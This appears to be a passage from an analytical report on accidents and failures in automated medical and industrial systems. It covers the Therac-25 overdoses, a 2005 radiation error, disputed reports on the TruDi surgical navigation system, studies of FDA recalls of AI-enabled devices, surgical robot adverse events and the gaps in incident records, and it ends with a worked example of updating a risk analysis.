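Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist in Tyler, found the cause after the second accident there. He and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce "Malfunction 54" at will. An AECL engineer who tried the same steps could not reproduce the error until Hager explained that he had to type fast. The clinic had treated more than 500 patients on the machine before the first overdose. By the 3/n rule, 500 patients without an overdose support only the claim that fewer than about 1 in 170 would suffer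 one.

As its first remedy, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap of the "cursor up" key and disable the switch under it with tape. The FDA objected that the letter didn't describe the defect or the hazard.

The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. The software checked the turntable only if a counter was not zero. Each pass through a routine added one to the counter, which could not hold a number above 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. The operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment, so the software skipped the check and the beam came on while the turntable held only a mirror for aligning the patient.

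Correcting the typing fault would not have prevented this accident, but an AECL manager told the FDA that the full set of changes planned after Tyler would have. Hospitals had not yet received those changes, which included a circuit to shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software commanded. The final modifications also added a separate sensor for the turntable's position and interlocks that blocked the beam if that position was wrong, and they required operators to re-enter the whole prescription after a dose fault.

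The best evidence for hardware interlocks comes from the older Therac-20, which contained the same software error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, new students edited prescriptions in unusual ways and sometimes blew the machine's fuses three times a week. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt.

### The New York error of 2005

In March 2005, St. Vincent's Hospital in Manhattan treated a man for throat cancer with a radiation beam that the moving leaves of a collimator were meant to shape. After the first few treatments, his doctor asked for a new plan that would better protect his teeth. A *New York Times* investigation made the case widely known in 2010.

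The planning software crashed while a physicist was saving the new plan. It had stored the intended strength of radiation across each beam, but not the leaf positions needed to produce that pattern. When the physicist reopened the plan, the dose picture looked right because the software calculated it from the stored pattern.

The treatment machine received a command to deliver the radiation without instructions for the metal leaves that shape the beam, so they stayed wide open. The patient received about 13 gray on each of three days, several times the intended dose, over a much larger area than planned. He died in 2007.

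The treatment console showed that the leaves were open, but the staff did not notice. The hospital's procedures called for testing the plan on the machine before treatment and for a second physicist to review it. Staff ran the test only after the third treatment, and it revealed the error at once. The software's maker later added a safeguard against plans with missing leaf positions.

The dose picture accurately showed the plan the physicist intended, but not the command the machine received. A second program that calculated the dose from the actual leaf positions would have revealed the difference. An even simpler check would have rejected any plan of this type that had no leaf positions.

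### Recent injuries and the role of AI

The part AI played in recent injuries is much harder to establish. The best-documented dispute concerns the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. TruDi is an advisory system because the surgeon moves the instrument.

Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, compares reports to the FDA before and after a manufacturer added machine learning to its surgical navigation system in 2021. In about three years before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly when the system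 allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

Two patients who had strokes after damage to a carotid artery are suing. One lawsuit alleges that the company that sold the system accepted 80% accuracy as a goal for some of the new technology. The company denies the allegations, and its current owner says no credible evidence connects the AI with any injury. Reuters could not independently verify the claims.

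The increase in reports is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that AI made the system more dangerous, because the report does not give the number of operations in either period. If surgeons used TruDi ten times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would have changed little.

The evidence for a separate software fault is stronger. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that one software version displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping tool, in the wrong place. The error could lead to damage to the base of the skull, a leak of fluid from around the brain, or impaired vision. FDA gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI. The recall does not explain the strokes, because it concerns the curette and both lawsuits describe operations with a balloon.

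The number of incident reports can overstate how often a device failed. There were at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company told Reuters that its device had missed only one, and attributed some of the others to how data appeared on the screen. Medtronic has an interest in that conclusion, but it also has technical records that outsiders lack.

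Reports of industrial accidents can also leave the cause unclear. In November 2023, a robot that handled boxes of peppers crushed a technician to death at a sorting centre in South Korea. He was checking the robot's sensor, and early press reports said that the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box. The robot was a controlling system because it moved without a person approving each movement. The early reports did not establish whether a learned model, an ordinary sensor or the maintenance procedure was at fault. Cutting the robot's power before the inspection would have protected him whichever of these was at fault.

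### Fourteen years of reports on surgical robots

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, used a language-processing program to search more than 2.9 million reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database, and reviewed the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period.

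The surgical robots were not AI systems. They mainly copied the movements of a surgeon's hands, so they neither advised the surgeon nor controlled the instruments independently. Still, some of their failures are relevant to any machine that moves instruments inside a patient. In 1,078 reports, instruments operated in unintended ways, such as moving without a command, failing to work, or switching on or off by themselves. These reports included 52 injuries and two deaths.

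The reports show that detecting a fault does not end the risk. The robots' safety mechanisms interrupted some operations by putting the system into a safety state, and the team had to restart it, continue without the robot or reschedule. About a tenth of the reports describe such interruptions. In one case, a component failed and the robot could not recover. The surgeon kept the camera going by hand instead of changing to a non-robotic operation. The procedure became very long and injured the patient.

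The rate of injuries and deaths stayed roughly constant from 2007, at 83 per 100,000 robotic operations. The death rate was about nine times higher in heart, chest, head and neck surgery than in other specialties, but those operations are riskier to begin with, so the difference can't be attributed to the robot alone. Of 86 deaths reported up to 2012, the people who filed the reports attributed half to the inherent risks of surgery and gave no cause for almost a third.

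The counts are still in use, and a 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, calls them the most comprehensive data on adverse events in robotic surgery. A narrower study by Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 521 reports on hip replacements from 2017 to 2021, describing 546 separate events. Hardware failures during the operation made up 56% of these events. An analyst who focuses on the AI model could easily overlook such failures.

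### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

A recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a product that breaks the rules or may be unsafe. Many recalls require only a software update. Three recent studies count recalls of AI-enabled devices in the United States: Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*; Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*; and Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

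| Study | Devices | Recalls | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950, checked in November 2024 | 182, affecting 60 devices | Matched FDA's list of AI devices to its recall database |
| Chen and colleagues | 878, authorised from 1997 to March 2024 | 162 | Sorted recalls by their recorded root cause |
| Ren and colleagues | 903, authorised from 1995 to August 2024 | 43 devices recalled | Measured the time from authorisation to recall and compared it with reported problems |

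About 5% to 6% of the devices were recalled. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for all devices that reached the market by the same route. The most common reason, behind 109 of the 182 recalls, was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, which a closed-loop system would act on before any clinician saw it.

Among devices that combine software with hardware, 29 of 239 (12%) were recalled, compared with 14 of 664 (2%) for software alone. After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that the recall rate was 4.5 times higher for the combined devices (95% credible interval 1.9 to 10.7). This difference can't be read as the effect of control compared with advice, because hardware adds parts that can break, and some combined devices, such as a scanner with built-in AI, may only display an image for a doctor to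 interpret.

The studies differ on how much clinical testing matters. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices with no reported validation. In Ren and colleagues' data, 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But the difference was much smaller in their full model, where the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges for these estimates overlapped widely. Testing before sale may prevent recalls, or careful manufacturers may both test more and make fewer mistakes.

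Recorded causes, most of which manufacturers supply, reveal little about the AI itself. Chen and colleagues found that 42% of recalls had "software design" as their root cause, and manufacturers were still investigating another 23%. "Software design" could cover both a badly trained network and a programming error in the display.

Recall counts also depend on how closely companies look for faults. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may press companies to launch products too early. Larger companies may also sell more units and have more staff to find faults, so some of their recalls may reflect good monitoring.

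### Insulin pumps and workplace robots

Automated insulin pumps show why an investigation has to cover the whole system. In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of its pump's phone app because the app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra radio traffic drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down and stop delivering insulin, sometimes sooner than the patient expected. By mid-April, there were 224 reported injuries and no reported deaths.

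The patient would have gone without insulin even if the dosing algorithm had made every decision correctly. The insulin trials could not have revealed the fault, which was in an app version released years later. To catch such a fault in the earlier STPA, an analyst would have to draw the phone's connection to the pump's battery as well as to the dose command.

Records of workplace robot accidents are sparse. A search of US fatal injury records for robot-related keywords found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017. In most, a stationary robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. A similar search of employers' reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022 found 77 robot accidents with 93 injuries. Stationary robots mostly injured fingers, heads and torsos, and mobile robots mostly injured legs and feet.

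Most of these robots probably followed fixed programs, so the counts do not give an injury rate for AI, but they do show which situations deserve attention. Fences protect workers during production, but maintenance workers have to go behind them. If someone restarts the machine while a colleague is still inside, a robot with learned behavior is harder to predict than one that follows a fixed program.

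### What the records leave out

Incident databases miss many events. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that the FDA's MAUDE database contained malfunction reports for 0.46% of robotic surgeries, while hospitals that published their own data reported an average malfunction rate of 3%. If those hospitals were typical, the database missed about 85% of malfunctions. Leveson and Turner cite an older estimate by a US government watchdog that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

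Some counts are too high because the FDA can receive several reports of one incident. Publicity also changes how often people report. Reports of broken robotic instruments rose suddenly after mid-2012, which Alemzadeh and colleagues link to a change in the manufacturer's reporting practice and to public concern about robotic surgery. The increase by itself therefore doesn't show that the instruments became worse.

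Incident records often omit the number of times a device was used, so ten injuries could mean one in 1,000 uses or one in a million. Alemzadeh and colleagues could calculate rates for surgical robots only because the manufacturer published the number of operations. Outsiders have no equivalent figure for most AI devices or for nearly all industrial robots.

The AI's role in an incident is also hard to determine. Reuters identified 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, but only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a study of reports on devices authorised from 2010 to 2023, found much of the information missing, vague or misleading. The database does not record the size, origin or representativeness of a model's training data, so investigators can't use it to find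 out whether a device fails more often on patients unlike those in its training data.

Near misses are the largest gap in incident records. A centre in Chicago had repeated blown fuses on its Therac-20 from the time it acquired the machine, but staff treated them as a nuisance until news of the Tyler accidents led a physicist to investigate. Each blown fuse meant the interlock had stopped a dangerous setting, but public databases usually receive no report until something worse happens.

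Finally, most AI-enabled medical devices only advise. Radiology accounts for 78% of those the FDA has cleared, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a 2026 article. Statistics on all AI devices therefore mostly describe software that helps doctors interpret images, and are weak evidence about a model that controls a pump.

### What manufacturers disclose

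Outsiders also know little about the risk analyses behind these products. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined FDA's public decision summaries for every AI device cleared from September 1995 to July 2023. Only 6.1% of the summaries reported safety risks. Most gave no study design, and those that did usually described a retrospective study, which uses existing data. Peer-reviewed journals had published results for 39.4% of the devices.

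Manufacturers usually keep the full risk file confidential, so a short public summary does not prove that they did little work. But a hospital that has not seen the file cannot judge the analysis or check whether the manufacturer considered the hospital's own patients and equipment.

Disclosure is no better for devices that have been recalled. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reported clinical studies for 13 of 43 recalled devices, only four of which included details of the study's design. The audit of decision summaries found adverse events for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI, so the few recorded problems do not prove that AI devices are unusually bad.

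In 1987, users of the Therac-25 asked its manufacturer, AECL, for the source code and a printed record of the machine's actions. AECL refused to provide the code and said the computer had too little memory to produce the record. Its representative said that two outside experts had reviewed the software, but could not name them.

Leveson and Turner describe a more open arrangement in the US Air Force. Companies that build its space systems must give users a report on the hazards, tests, operating limits and any earlier accidents with similar equipment, and keep it up to date. They consider the full programme impractical for commercial products, but suggest that regulators could require similar information. If every manufacturer had to provide it, none would lose sales by being the only one to admit to faults.

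### Returning a failure to the risk analysis

The TruDi recall shows how a reported failure can add to a risk analysis. Suppose the original analysis listed "the display shows the wrong instrument position" but considered only random causes, such as a damaged sensor. The recall adds a scenario in which every part works as designed, but a software update makes the display show the wrong position for one particular tool.

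This scenario leads to a new constraint that the system must not display a tool's position until someone has tested that tool with the installed software version. Before each operation, the surgeon could also touch the tool's tip to a point of known position and check that the display shows that position. Analysts should then look for other tools and settings that the same update could affect.

The probability of a wrong display changes too. In this illustration, the analysts had estimated a wrong display in 1 of 100,000 operations. If surgeons use the affected curette in 1 operation in 20, the faulty version gives a wrong display that often, which is 5,000 times the estimated rate.

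A single failure with no known cause is weaker evidence. If the estimate of 1 in 100,000 is right, the chance of at least one failure in 20,000 operations is about 18%, so one report would not refute the estimate. If the manufacturer had claimed 1 in 10 million, the chance would be only 0.2%, so the analysts would have reason to doubt the claim.

The same fault would be more dangerous in a system that controlled the instrument. Suppose the display is wrong in 1 operation in 20, and surgeons notice nine out of ten of these errors because the tissue does not look or feel as they expect. A dangerous error would then remain in 1 operation in 200. A robot that steered the curette by the displayed position alone would act on every error, or in 1 operation in 20. The manufacturer could not reuse the advisory system's injury record for the robot, because that record would omit the accidents that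 surgeons had prevented.
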